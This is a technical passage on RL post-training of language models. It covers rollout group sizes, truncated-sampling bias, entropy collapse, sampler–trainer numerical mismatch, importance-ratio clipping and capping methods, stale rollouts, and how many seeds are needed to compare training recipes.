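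The team then made twelve changes to the recipe, including different learning rates, another optimizer, a KL penalty, division by the group's standard deviation, and models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In all 13 settings, 910 runs in total, the count of groups predicted success better than the count of attempts or distinct problems. But the threshold changed with the recipe, as lower learning rates or plain gradient descent required two to three times as many successful groups, and a KL penalty about one and a half times as many. When the team left lower learning rates or new model sizes out of the fit, the fitted curve also failed to predict their results. The threshold of 35 therefore won't carry over to a large model, though an engineer can still estimate $D$ from the starting model before starting a run.

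### Choosing prompts

When answers are checked, the most useful prompts are those the policy solves some of the time. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept synthetic agent tasks only if the model solved them at least once in 100 attempts. This filter is loose, since a task with a 1 percent success rate passes it 63 percent of the time, yet only 15 percent of groups of 16 responses to that task would contain both successes and failures.

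Conversely, filters based on few attempts make some solvable problems look unsolvable. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) used four attempts per problem to help grade the difficulty of its fine-tuning data. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time fails all four attempts 81 percent of the time.

A success rate near 50 percent can also be misleading. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions almost always produces mixed groups, even though the reward doesn't depend on its reasoning. Liu and colleagues removed many such questions for *Tricks or Traps?* after finding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

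The difficulty of the prompts relative to the fine-tuning data also matters. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with relabelled numbers and checked its final answers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, others for the unknown starting number. The fine-tuning data showed forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or a random mixture of both. On longer problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on the mixture to at least 95 percent, because the model learned which method suited which problem. The models trained on only one method levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent. None of the models developed a new method, and reinforcement learning improved the existing ones only when its problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning data.

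### Dropping or replacing tied groups

As the policy improves, more groups consist only of correct answers. An engineer can drop them, but the batch then shrinks by a different amount at each step, and the gradient gets noisier. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training on mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling, which continues until the batch contains a fixed number of mixed groups, meaning groups with both correct and incorrect answers. If 34 percent of groups are mixed, it takes about three samples to get a usable group, and if 8 percent are, it takes about 13.

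The extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow a run down, because the longest responses often determine how long each step takes. With Qwen2.5-32B, dynamic sampling raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50, the largest gain of DAPO's five changes. But the team added the changes one after another, so the gain may depend on the four already in place. (The section on training recipes covers ScaleRL's results on filtering.)

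Replacing tied groups can also leave a batch with fewer examples from tasks that produce many of them. *MiMo-V2.6* filters out tied groups too, and uses a separate component to keep the mixture of tasks stable.

### Rollouts per prompt

With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Suppose the budget is 4,096 rollouts and the policy solves each prompt 5 percent of the time. Sampling 8 responses per prompt covers 512 prompts and produces about 172 groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. Sampling 64 per prompt covers only 64 prompts and produces about 62 such groups.

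Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, derive the effect on noise. For $B$ rollouts in groups of $G$ and a known baseline, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{G}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

where the two matrices describe how gradients vary among responses to one prompt and between prompts. Only the second term depends on $G$, so one rollout per prompt is best. Measurements on a 7B model with checked answers agreed: the gradient was noisier with eight rollouts per prompt than with one, especially when the prompts came from several domains.

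Both conditions in that test used baselines computed from eight other rollouts, which did not count towards the budget. GRPO has to estimate the baseline from the group itself, so with a single rollout the advantage is always zero. Choi and colleagues' own method samples two rollouts per prompt and predicts the baseline for each from the model's internal activations on the other. Given equal compute, it outperformed DAPO, which used groups of eight, on six kinds of checked tasks.

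Sixteen rollouts per prompt is a common compromise. DAPO used it with 512 prompts per step, and *MiMo-V2.6* with 1,568.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

A higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely, which adds variety to a group of responses but also produces more errors. Truncation reduces both variety and errors by excluding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. Truncation protects long responses, in which even a small chance of error per token adds up. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being nonsense, a response of 5,000 tokens contains five nonsense tokens on average.

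The trouble starts when the training software computes probabilities without the truncation. Take a policy with four possible next tokens and top-p sampling at 0.95:

| Token | Policy | Truncated sampler | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.612 | +0.012 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.306 | +0.006 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.082 | +0.002 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | −0.020 |

If every sampled token had an advantage of +1, the average update under exact sampling would be zero, which is why subtracting a baseline is harmless. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) show in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that with truncation, the average update moves the network's raw outputs in proportion to the last column. The policy becomes more concentrated. With an advantage of −1, the signs flip, and token D becomes more probable even though the policy never sampled it.

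The advantages in a group add up to zero, but they don't cancel if long responses carry more weight. Suppose three correct responses score 1 and have 500 tokens each, and a fourth scores 0 because the software cut it off at 2,000 tokens. The advantages are +0.25 and −0.75 before any division, and the average over all 3,500 tokens is −0.32. This negative average pushes the policy away from the sampler and flattens the policy's distribution. If the engineer masks the cut-off response but still counts its score in the group's mean, the average over the remaining tokens is +0.25, which makes the distribution more concentrated.

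Importance ratios do not fix this error, because no weighting of the sampled tokens can make up for a token that the sampler never draws. The ratio of the policy's probability to the sampler's is 0.98 for each of A, B and C, so weighting by it shrinks the error by 2 percent.

A stored sampling mask does fix it. While generating, the software records the set $S$ of kept tokens at each position. The training software then uses

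$$\tilde\pi_\theta(a) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\sum_{v\in S}\pi_\theta(v)} \quad\text{for } a \in S, \qquad \tilde\pi_\theta(a) = 0 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

which gives A a probability of 0.612 in both places. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trained this way with top-p sampling and reports that it kept the language of responses consistent. Its reinforcement learning stage mixed checked tasks with general requests scored by a learned reward model, so the method is not limited to verifiable rewards. The idea of training on a truncated vocabulary is older: *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) restricted the policy to its most probable tokens.

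Training with the mask improves the truncated policy. Tokens outside $S$ receive no direct gradient at that position, so the deployed model should use the same truncation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) avoids this problem by sampling at temperature 1 without top-p or top-k.

### Length limits

A score of 0 for every cut-off response corrupts the reward, because some of these responses contain sound reasoning.

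Masking, which leaves these responses out of the loss, raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 in the DAPO experiments. Dropping masked responses before computing the group's mean avoids the positive shift in the example above.

A length penalty discourages long responses before they reach the limit. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer scores 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and 0 at the limit, which is still more than any wrong answer scores. With masking and one other change already in place, adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41.

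With a forced ending, the software interrupts the reasoning shortly before the limit, inserts a phrase such as "time is up", and lets the model answer from its reasoning so far. The check then has an answer to score. The loss must exclude the inserted words, because the policy did not generate them.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

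It is 0.95 for the four tokens above and zero when one token has all the probability. It often falls during training because successful responses consist mostly of tokens that were already likely, and reinforcing them makes them even more likely. In early GRPO runs for DAPO, some groups ended up with nearly identical responses. The responses in such a group usually all receive the same reward, so the gradient disappears and the policy stops improving. DAPO's main remedy was asymmetric clipping, which the next section explains.

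Sampling settings can speed up the fall or reverse it. Wang and colleagues trained a 2B model on mathematics with checked answers and measured the change in entropy per step, in thousandths:

| Sampling | Cut-off responses masked | Cut-off responses counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| truncated, uncorrected | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| truncated, corrected in training | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| exact | −0.4 | −1.1 |

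With uncorrected truncation, counting cut-off responses as failures made entropy rise sharply, and accuracy fell from about 46 percent to zero within 50 steps. Masking those responses instead reduced entropy from 0.30 to 0.07 in 100 steps. These low-entropy runs improved fastest at first, averaging 65 percent accuracy at step 25, compared with 56 percent for the corrected runs. By step 100, they were still at 65 percent, while the corrected runs had reached 69 percent. With two or three seeds each, the final gap is suggestive at best, but early progress was clearly a poor predictor of final accuracy.

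Correcting with importance ratios removed only 2 percent of the gap between masking and failing, and taking four clipped updates per batch made the gap seven times larger. When responses were sampled without correction at a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the sampling distribution, masking raised entropy and failing lowered it. The size of the effect depends on the model, and entropy in a 7B OLMo model changed about an eighth as much.

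An engineer can have this problem without choosing to truncate. Wang and colleagues found that some software samples with top-p and top-k by default, or takes these settings from a file supplied with the model. The current version of ROLL, the software used for *Tricks or Traps?*, truncates by default without a correction. That study sampled with a top-p of 0.99 and a top-k of 100, so some of the benefit it found from masking may have come from the mismatch.

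### How much variety a model needs

A mathematics model needs to produce varied responses mainly during training, so that groups of sampled responses contain both successes and failures. After training, variety is useful only if someone samples several attempts and checks them. If the model gives one answer per problem, it can safely use the same correct method every time.

How much an assistant's responses should vary depends on the request. A question about a train connection should get the same answer every time, but people who ask for a story or a name for a café don't all want the same one. A reward model that scores responses one at a time cannot detect when they repeat each other. The training objective also reduces variety, as in the earlier example where a 60 to 40 split in preferences became an optimal split of 98 to 2. Sampling at a higher temperature during training would not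 change that optimum if the training software applies the same temperature when it computes the probabilities of responses.

Collapse is also harder to notice with a learned reward, because nearly identical responses still get slightly different scores and the gradient never vanishes. Reward models that favor long answers may speed up the collapse. Wang and colleagues' argument implies that higher scores for longer responses give the average token a positive advantage, so uncorrected truncation would make the policy more concentrated. Their experiments used only math problems with checked answers.

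A model can express one idea in many wordings, so entropy alone is not enough to measure the variety of an assistant's responses. A better test is to sample perhaps 20 responses to each of a set of open-ended requests, count the distinct ideas, and compare the count with the starting model's. Raising the temperature after release recovers little of the variety that training removed. If one of two options has a probability of 99.99 percent, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the other's probability from 0.01 percent to only 0.05 percent.

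## Training on samples that the current model did not produce

The policy gradient formula assumes that the current policy sampled every rollout and that the training software has the exact sampling probabilities. Neither assumption holds in real runs, because many rollouts come from older weights, and the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Either problem can ruin a run after hundreds of apparently normal steps. Nearly all the published evidence comes from tasks with automatically checked answers, mostly mathematics, although the calculations are the same with a learned reward.

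### Stale rollouts and engine mismatch

Rollouts become stale when the weights change between sampling and training. This happens when a training run makes several updates from one batch. DeepSeek-R1 makes 16 updates from each set of rollouts, so the last update uses data that is 15 updates old. Rollouts also become stale when sampling and training run in parallel. Responses vary in length, and waiting for the longest one leaves hardware idle, so an asynchronous system keeps sampling while other machines update the weights.

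*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that the delay grows while the sampler writes a response and again while the finished response waits for training. Some systems change the weights partway through a response, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Accepting the delay makes training faster. For example, the asynchronous method in *COPC* (2026) runs 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

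Engine mismatch arises because teams generate text with programs built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with different ones. Each token therefore has three probabilities: $\mu$, with which the sampler drew it; $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which the training software computes for the same old weights; and $\pi_\theta$, which it computes for the current weights. They combine as

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \rho\,k, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, \qquad k = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

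The update ratio $\rho$ measures how far training has moved the policy since it sampled the token. The mismatch ratio $k$ would be 1 if the two programs agreed. *Stale but Stable* warns that asynchronous systems often provide only the product of these ratios, which mixes the two effects.

Small differences in token probabilities add up over a long response, and a consistent bias is far more dangerous than random noise of the same size. Suppose the training software gives every token of an 8,000-token response a probability 0.1 percent lower than the sampler did. The difference is hard to notice on any single token, but $0.999^{8000}$ is about 0.0003, so the whole response is about 3,000 times less probable in the training software than in the sampler. If errors of the same size were randomly positive or negative, most would cancel, and the two probabilities for the whole response would typically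 differ by about 9 percent.

### Which tokens PPO's clipping silences

Clipping removes a token's gradient only once its ratio has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favors. If the ratio has moved in the opposite direction, the token keeps its gradient, multiplied by the ratio. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 counts ten times as much as it would at a ratio of 1. The training library verl therefore drops tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio above 3.

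Qi and colleagues showed that the limits mainly affect rare tokens, because each limit is relative to the token's starting probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to be 1.08.

Some of the tokens that clipping excludes from the update are useful. In *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team multiplied importance ratios by random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2 while training on mathematics. When the noise affected which tokens were clipped, training became unstable and entropy collapsed. When the true ratios determined which tokens were clipped and the noise changed only the size of the updates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at about 40 percent, compared with 37 percent without noise. The gain came from tokens just outside the limit that the noise had brought back inside.

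The team turned this into a method that randomly readmits such tokens. The experiment also suggests one way engine mismatch could do harm, since errors in the ratio can change which tokens are clipped. However, few tokens' probabilities differ by as much as 20 percent between the two programs.

### Asymmetric clipping and entropy

DAPO raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, so that the probabilities of rare tokens in good responses could rise further. In a setup that already masked cut-off responses, this change raised the AIME score from 36 to 38.

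*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two limits affect variety differently. Language models usually favor one next token strongly. When Park and colleagues trained a 3B model on grade-school mathematics, a single token had at least 90 percent of the probability at 78 percent of positions before training and at 92 percent of positions after 360 steps. A token that dominant rarely reaches either limit, so clipping acts mostly on its alternatives. The upper limit stops their probabilities from rising, which lowers entropy, and the lower limit stops them from falling, which raises entropy.

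The team proved this for a simplified policy and then trained real models on random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. With both limits set to 0.2, entropy still fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems with checked answers, switching off one limit at a time. The scores below are averages across four benchmarks and three runs.

| Clipping | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Average accuracy |
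| --- | --- | --- |
| both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| no upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| no lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit preserved more variety but did not improve single-attempt accuracy. It may also have made training less reliable. On one benchmark, MATH500, the standard deviation between runs was about 11 points without the upper limit and at most 2 with both limits. Raising the upper limit moderately, as DAPO does, is safer than removing it.

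### Capping, averaging and masking ratios

Weighting each response by its full probability ratio would be exact but very noisy, because a few enormous ratios from stale rollouts can dominate the update (*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, 2026). If one response in a group of 16 has a ratio of 100 and the others have a ratio of 1, that response carries 87 percent of the weight. Practical methods accept some bias to reduce the noise.

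CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model in 2025, keeps every token but caps its weight. A token contributes

$$\min(\rho_t, C)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

to the gradient, and the software treats the weight as a fixed number. With $C = 2$, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5 keeps a weight of 1.5, where PPO would give it none. Since the cap doesn't stop a token that has already risen far, something else has to limit drift, such as taking few updates per batch. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) applies the same cap to engine mismatch by multiplying each token's usual loss by $\min(k_t, C)$.

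GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\Big)$$

where $T$ is the response's length in tokens. It then clips $s$ as PPO clips a token's ratio, but within a much narrower range. If one token in a 5,000-token response triples in probability and the rest stay the same, $s$ is 1.0002 and the response keeps its gradient, although PPO would have clipped that token. If every token becomes just 0.05 percent more probable, $s$ is 1.0005. The response as a whole is then 12 times more probable, and GSPO silences it if its advantage is positive.

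Masking drops a token or response whose ratio is too high or too low. IcePop, for example, keeps a token only if its mismatch ratio is between 0.5 and 5. The table shows common settings listed in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026).

| Method | Unit | Allowed ratio | Outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | token | 0.8 to 1.2 | no gradient if the token has moved in the intended direction |
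| DAPO | token | 0.8 to 1.28 | as in PPO |
| CISPO, TIS | token | up to 2 | weight capped at 2 |
| IcePop | token | 0.5 to 5 | token dropped |
| GSPO | response | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | as in PPO, for the whole response |

Such narrow limits can fail when the ratio includes engine mismatch. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, reports early runs that dropped responses whose geometric mean ratio was outside 0.999 to 1.001. This rejected up to 99 percent of the data, and training collapsed.

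### Where the mismatch arises and what it costs to remove

Computers round after every addition, so the result depends on the order. In Marek and Ryabinin's example of a 4-bit format, adding from left to right, 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 gives 3, but 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 gives 2. The sampler generates one token at a time, while the training software processes a whole response at once, so their kernels (the small programs that run each operation on the GPU) group the sums differently. Even the same kernel can change its order of addition when the batch size changes.

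The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but low precision. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. The output layer produces a raw score for each possible next token. Errors in these scores matter particularly because the software then exponentiates them. Rounding one score by 0.06 changes that token's probability by up to 6 percent.

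MiniMax-M1 therefore computes the output layer in 32-bit precision. This uses more memory and time, but only for one layer, and it leaves errors from earlier layers in place. (The section on training recipes covers ScaleRL's test of this change.)

FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps eight times finer than BF16's. Switching both programs to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it, according to Marek and Ryabinin. FP16 also has a much smaller range, so numbers above 65,504 overflow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* that this overflow can make gradients explode.

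Rounding differences cause an additional problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router in many of the layers sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a tiny rounding difference can change which one receives the token, and this affects every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the raw scores from the two programs. The differences stayed close to zero in a model without experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the programs chose different experts in more layers.

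Routing replay makes the training software reuse the sampler's choices of experts, which the sampler has to record. A model with 48 layers and eight experts per token needs 384 numbers per token, or about 3 megabytes for an 8,000-token response. Replay does not remove ordinary rounding errors, and when rollouts are stale, it trains the model along routes that the updated router might no longer choose.

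Identical kernels with a fixed order of addition remove the mismatch completely, but they require extensive engineering and use the hardware less efficiently, because the fastest order depends on the batch size.

### The dispute over why runs collapse

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for a numerical cause. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM. The first comparison took only one update from each batch, so that stale data could not interfere. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until step 280. Its reward on the training problems then fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and its validation reward fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the training reward kept rising to 0.75 and the validation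 reward to 0.53.

The team then ran GRPO on a 1.7B model, taking several updates from each batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM, they tried two ways of computing the importance ratio:

- Recomputation uses the training software's own probabilities for the old weights, so the ratio is $\rho$. The mismatch disappears from the formula but not from the data. Reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665.
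- Bypass uses the sampler's recorded probabilities, so the ratio is $\rho k$. The ratio then refers to the right distribution, but the gradient still improves the training software's version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry over to the sampler's version. Reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

Training with VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds. Training with vLLM came close to the VeXact run when the team capped token weights with TIS and rejected responses with a large accumulated mismatch. Engineers can therefore correct most of the damage without replacing their sampler, but the right thresholds are hard to find without an exact run for comparison.

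In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the collapse as an optimization failure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch and no KL penalty. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tried, only token-level TIS prevented the collapse, and most of the others led to a worse collapse. Training in FP16 also collapsed. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, so the mismatch can't be a fixed property of the software.

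A constant low learning rate slows down early learning, so Zhang and colleagues used response length to decide when to reduce the rate. Length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 110. Their upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so this jump raises the bound 9 to 16 times. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each 1.8 times as long as the run took to reach the jump, until the rate is a tenth of its starting value. This stabilized both the 4B model and an 8B one and improved peak accuracy. On the 4B model, halving every 125 or 204 steps worked, but halving every 250 only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models in the same family, so other teams will probably need to tune it.

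The experiment shows that smaller steps help, but it has no run without mismatch, so it can't show that mismatch was harmless. The theory behind the schedule also leaves this open. For a learning rate $\eta$, the expected improvement per step is at least

$$\eta\,(\text{progress} + \text{effect of bias}) - \eta^2\,(\text{noise penalty})$$

with small corrections. Halving $\eta$ halves the progress but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter. The effect of a consistent bias only halves, along with the progress. A lower learning rate is therefore a real cure for collapses caused by random noise, but where bias is the cause, it mostly postpones them.

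Marek and Ryabinin make the case for bias. For a single position in a response, let $s = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$ be the direction that makes the sampled token more probable. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,s] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A, s)$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to better results. The other term, called drift, is zero if the sampler and the training software agree, because then $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s] = 0$. Otherwise it pulls the policy towards the sampler's probabilities where the average advantage is positive and away from them where it is negative. The same effect explains why truncated sampling concentrated the policy, as described in the previous section. GRPO does not remove drift, because its advantages average zero over a group but not at each position, since a response that already contains an error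 will probably fail.

Drift can compound because the update moves the policy towards the sampler, the sampler then receives the new weights and applies the same rounding bias to them, and the next update moves the policy further. This would explain why supervised fine-tuning on another model's text is stable despite a far larger mismatch, since that text doesn't change as the model learns.

Score centering, the method Marek and Ryabinin propose, removes drift by subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]$ from $s$. The sampler has to record the probabilities of its 128 likeliest tokens at each position, and runs took at most about 1 percent longer. To create a severe mismatch, they stored the sampler's numbers in low-precision formats while training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics:

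| Sampler precision | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| coarser 8-bit, with a 4-bit cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are accuracy on the training problems. With an ordinary 8-bit sampler, even the uncorrected run was stable for 800 steps and reached 58 percent. But responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the team expects milder mismatch to cause similar damage over a longer run.

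Yu and colleagues focus on which tokens to correct. The same numerical disagreement changes the mismatch ratio a lot for an uncertain token and very little for a confident one. If $p$ is the training software's probability for a token and $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\epsilon}$$

With $e^{\epsilon} = 3$, the ratio is 2.8 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the first token's weight but not the second's. The team instead limited $e^{\epsilon}$ to 3.3 for every token, so the cap on $k$ is $1 + 2.3\,(1-p)$. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and three seeds.

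| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| confidence-dependent cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap did best on all three models, but by less than a point. With the other positive thresholds the team tried, Qwen1.5-MoE scored between 32.5 and 34.1, below IcePop, so the new cap's advantage depends on choosing the right threshold. The stronger finding is that a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.9, even though it cut about as many tokens as the new cap. Cutting the wrong tokens can therefore do more harm than leaving the mismatch uncorrected. FP16 barely helped on any of the three models, perhaps because finer rounding doesn't guarantee that both programs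 choose the same experts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues train the policy itself to avoid the mismatch. They subtract the absolute difference between the two programs' probabilities from each token's advantage. In tests on a 1.5B model, this penalty prevented collapse but slowed early learning and lowered the final score. Applying the penalty only to differences above a threshold worked better.

These explanations are more compatible than they appear in the papers. The VeXact comparison changed only the sampler, so mismatch alone can cause a collapse. Score centering subtracts only a bias, yet it kept training stable under severe mismatch, so bias probably matters more than random noise, at least in those conditions. The learning rate and response length then affect how soon the damage appears. Some uncorrected runs may therefore look healthy only because they ended before the damage appeared.

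### Training on stale rollouts

Corrections that work for one source of off-policy data can fail for the other. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 0.6B model on arithmetic puzzles, once with a low-precision sampler and once with a sampler that received new weights only every 64 steps. PPO and DAPO collapsed with the low-precision sampler but not with the stale rollouts. This makes sense because their clipping limits how far training moves the policy, and numerical errors don't come from training. Score centering alone was enough for the low-precision sampler, but with stale rollouts it worked best combined with TIS or masking.

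For *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu and colleagues decided separately for each response whether it was too stale to use. For each token, they compared the sampler's probability $\mu$ with the current policy's $\pi$:

$$d = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{\pi} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\pi}$$

The software averages $d$ over the response and drops the whole response if the average exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.001 and 0.01 in the experiments. Unlike a ratio, $d$ reflects how much probability has moved. It is 0.009 for an unlikely token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and 0.18 for a likely token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

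Dropping whole responses worked much better than dropping individual tokens. With the same measure and threshold on a 1.5B mathematics model, the version that dropped tokens collapsed by step 1,237, while the one that dropped responses was still stable at step 2,160. Hu and colleagues explain that a dropped token remains in the context of every later token, so the later tokens still follow text that the current policy might not have written.

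In a longer run on rollouts about four updates old, average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 21.7 to 33.7 percent over 6,000 updates with the filter and reached 30.6 percent without it. The unfiltered run kept improving for about 4,000 updates, so a short trial would not have shown the difference.

The method samples one rollout per prompt, so no response waits for the rest of its group. Its baseline is the average reward of the batch. This makes the loss sensitive to length, because long failures can outweigh short successes. When the team switched from per-response to per-token averaging in a tool-use run, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8 to 45.3 percent within about 150 updates.

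Training with the filter can use stale data, but fresher data still gives better results. With the same number of rollouts and updates, collecting a new batch for every update gave an average score of 28.5 on three mathematics benchmarks, while splitting a larger batch into four successive updates gave 26.8.

Stale data causes a further problem for PPO, whose advantages depend on value estimates for responses that an older policy wrote. *COPC* corrects these estimates as well as the token weights. On a search task, it stayed stable while most of the asynchronous methods it was compared with collapsed late in training.

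The learning rate also determines how much delay a run can tolerate, because stability depends on how far the policy has moved since sampling. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) therefore studies stability as a function of both delay and learning rate. A team that doubles the delay will probably need a lower learning rate.

### What to check first

Before a long run, a team should take a few hundred rollouts and compare the sampler's recorded probabilities with those the training software computes from the same weights. The comparison should cover the largest differences as well as the average, because in one of the GRPO runs with vLLM the average difference was small but the worst tokens differed by nearly a factor of 3. If almost every token differs, the likely cause is a bug or a setting, such as truncated sampling, a different temperature, active dropout or weights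 that failed to update. If a mixture-of-experts model shows large differences on only a few tokens, routing is the first cause to check, and a test with replay can confirm it.

The same comparison should continue during training. With recomputation, a plot of the KL divergence between the current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ leaves out the sampler. In the VeXact experiments, that plot stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

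If a run starts to collapse, the team can restart it from a checkpoint saved before the decline, with fresh rollouts and one update per batch. If training is then stable, stale data was probably the cause, and shortening the delay or filtering out stale responses should help. If the run collapses again and the reward is sound, the team can cap or mask the mismatch ratio, which requires only probabilities that the software already records. Lowering the learning rate is just as easy, but a run that it stabilizes may still have a mismatch. A short run with identical kernels for generation and training can show whether the mismatch is causing the collapse, even if those kernels are too slow for the full run.

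## Comparing training recipes

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds end with different scores. To tell whether a setting matters, an engineer needs enough runs to separate its effect from chance. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the true difference between two recipes, the usual calculation gives the number of runs per recipe as

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

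Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, a test at the 5 percent significance level needs 16 runs of each recipe to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 5 points, 44 runs for a gain of 3 points, and 99 for a gain of 2 points.

Other teams have measured much less noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about half a point, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem. Three pairs of runs were enough to show a gain of about 2 points over GRPO. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1 point for a 35B agent. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning a 35B model with different seeds gave accuracies up to 7.7 points apart, a wider range than any change of data or recipe produced. Averaging over more problems and attempts reduces noise, which may explain some of these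 differences. Estimates from three seeds are also rough, since the true standard deviation could be six times the measured one.

The seed can even determine which method wins. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. In the main experiment, the variant solved 8.6 percent of AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 7.6 percent for GRPO. With two other seeds, GRPO was slightly ahead. The variant's advantage with 256 attempts per problem held for all three seeds. The method in *QLPO* (2026) shortened a 7B model's responses by 27 percent. That effect was clear over three seeds, but the accuracy gain of 0.3 points was within the noise. It therefore makes sense to repeat the baseline with several seeds before testing changes.

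### Why published advice conflicts

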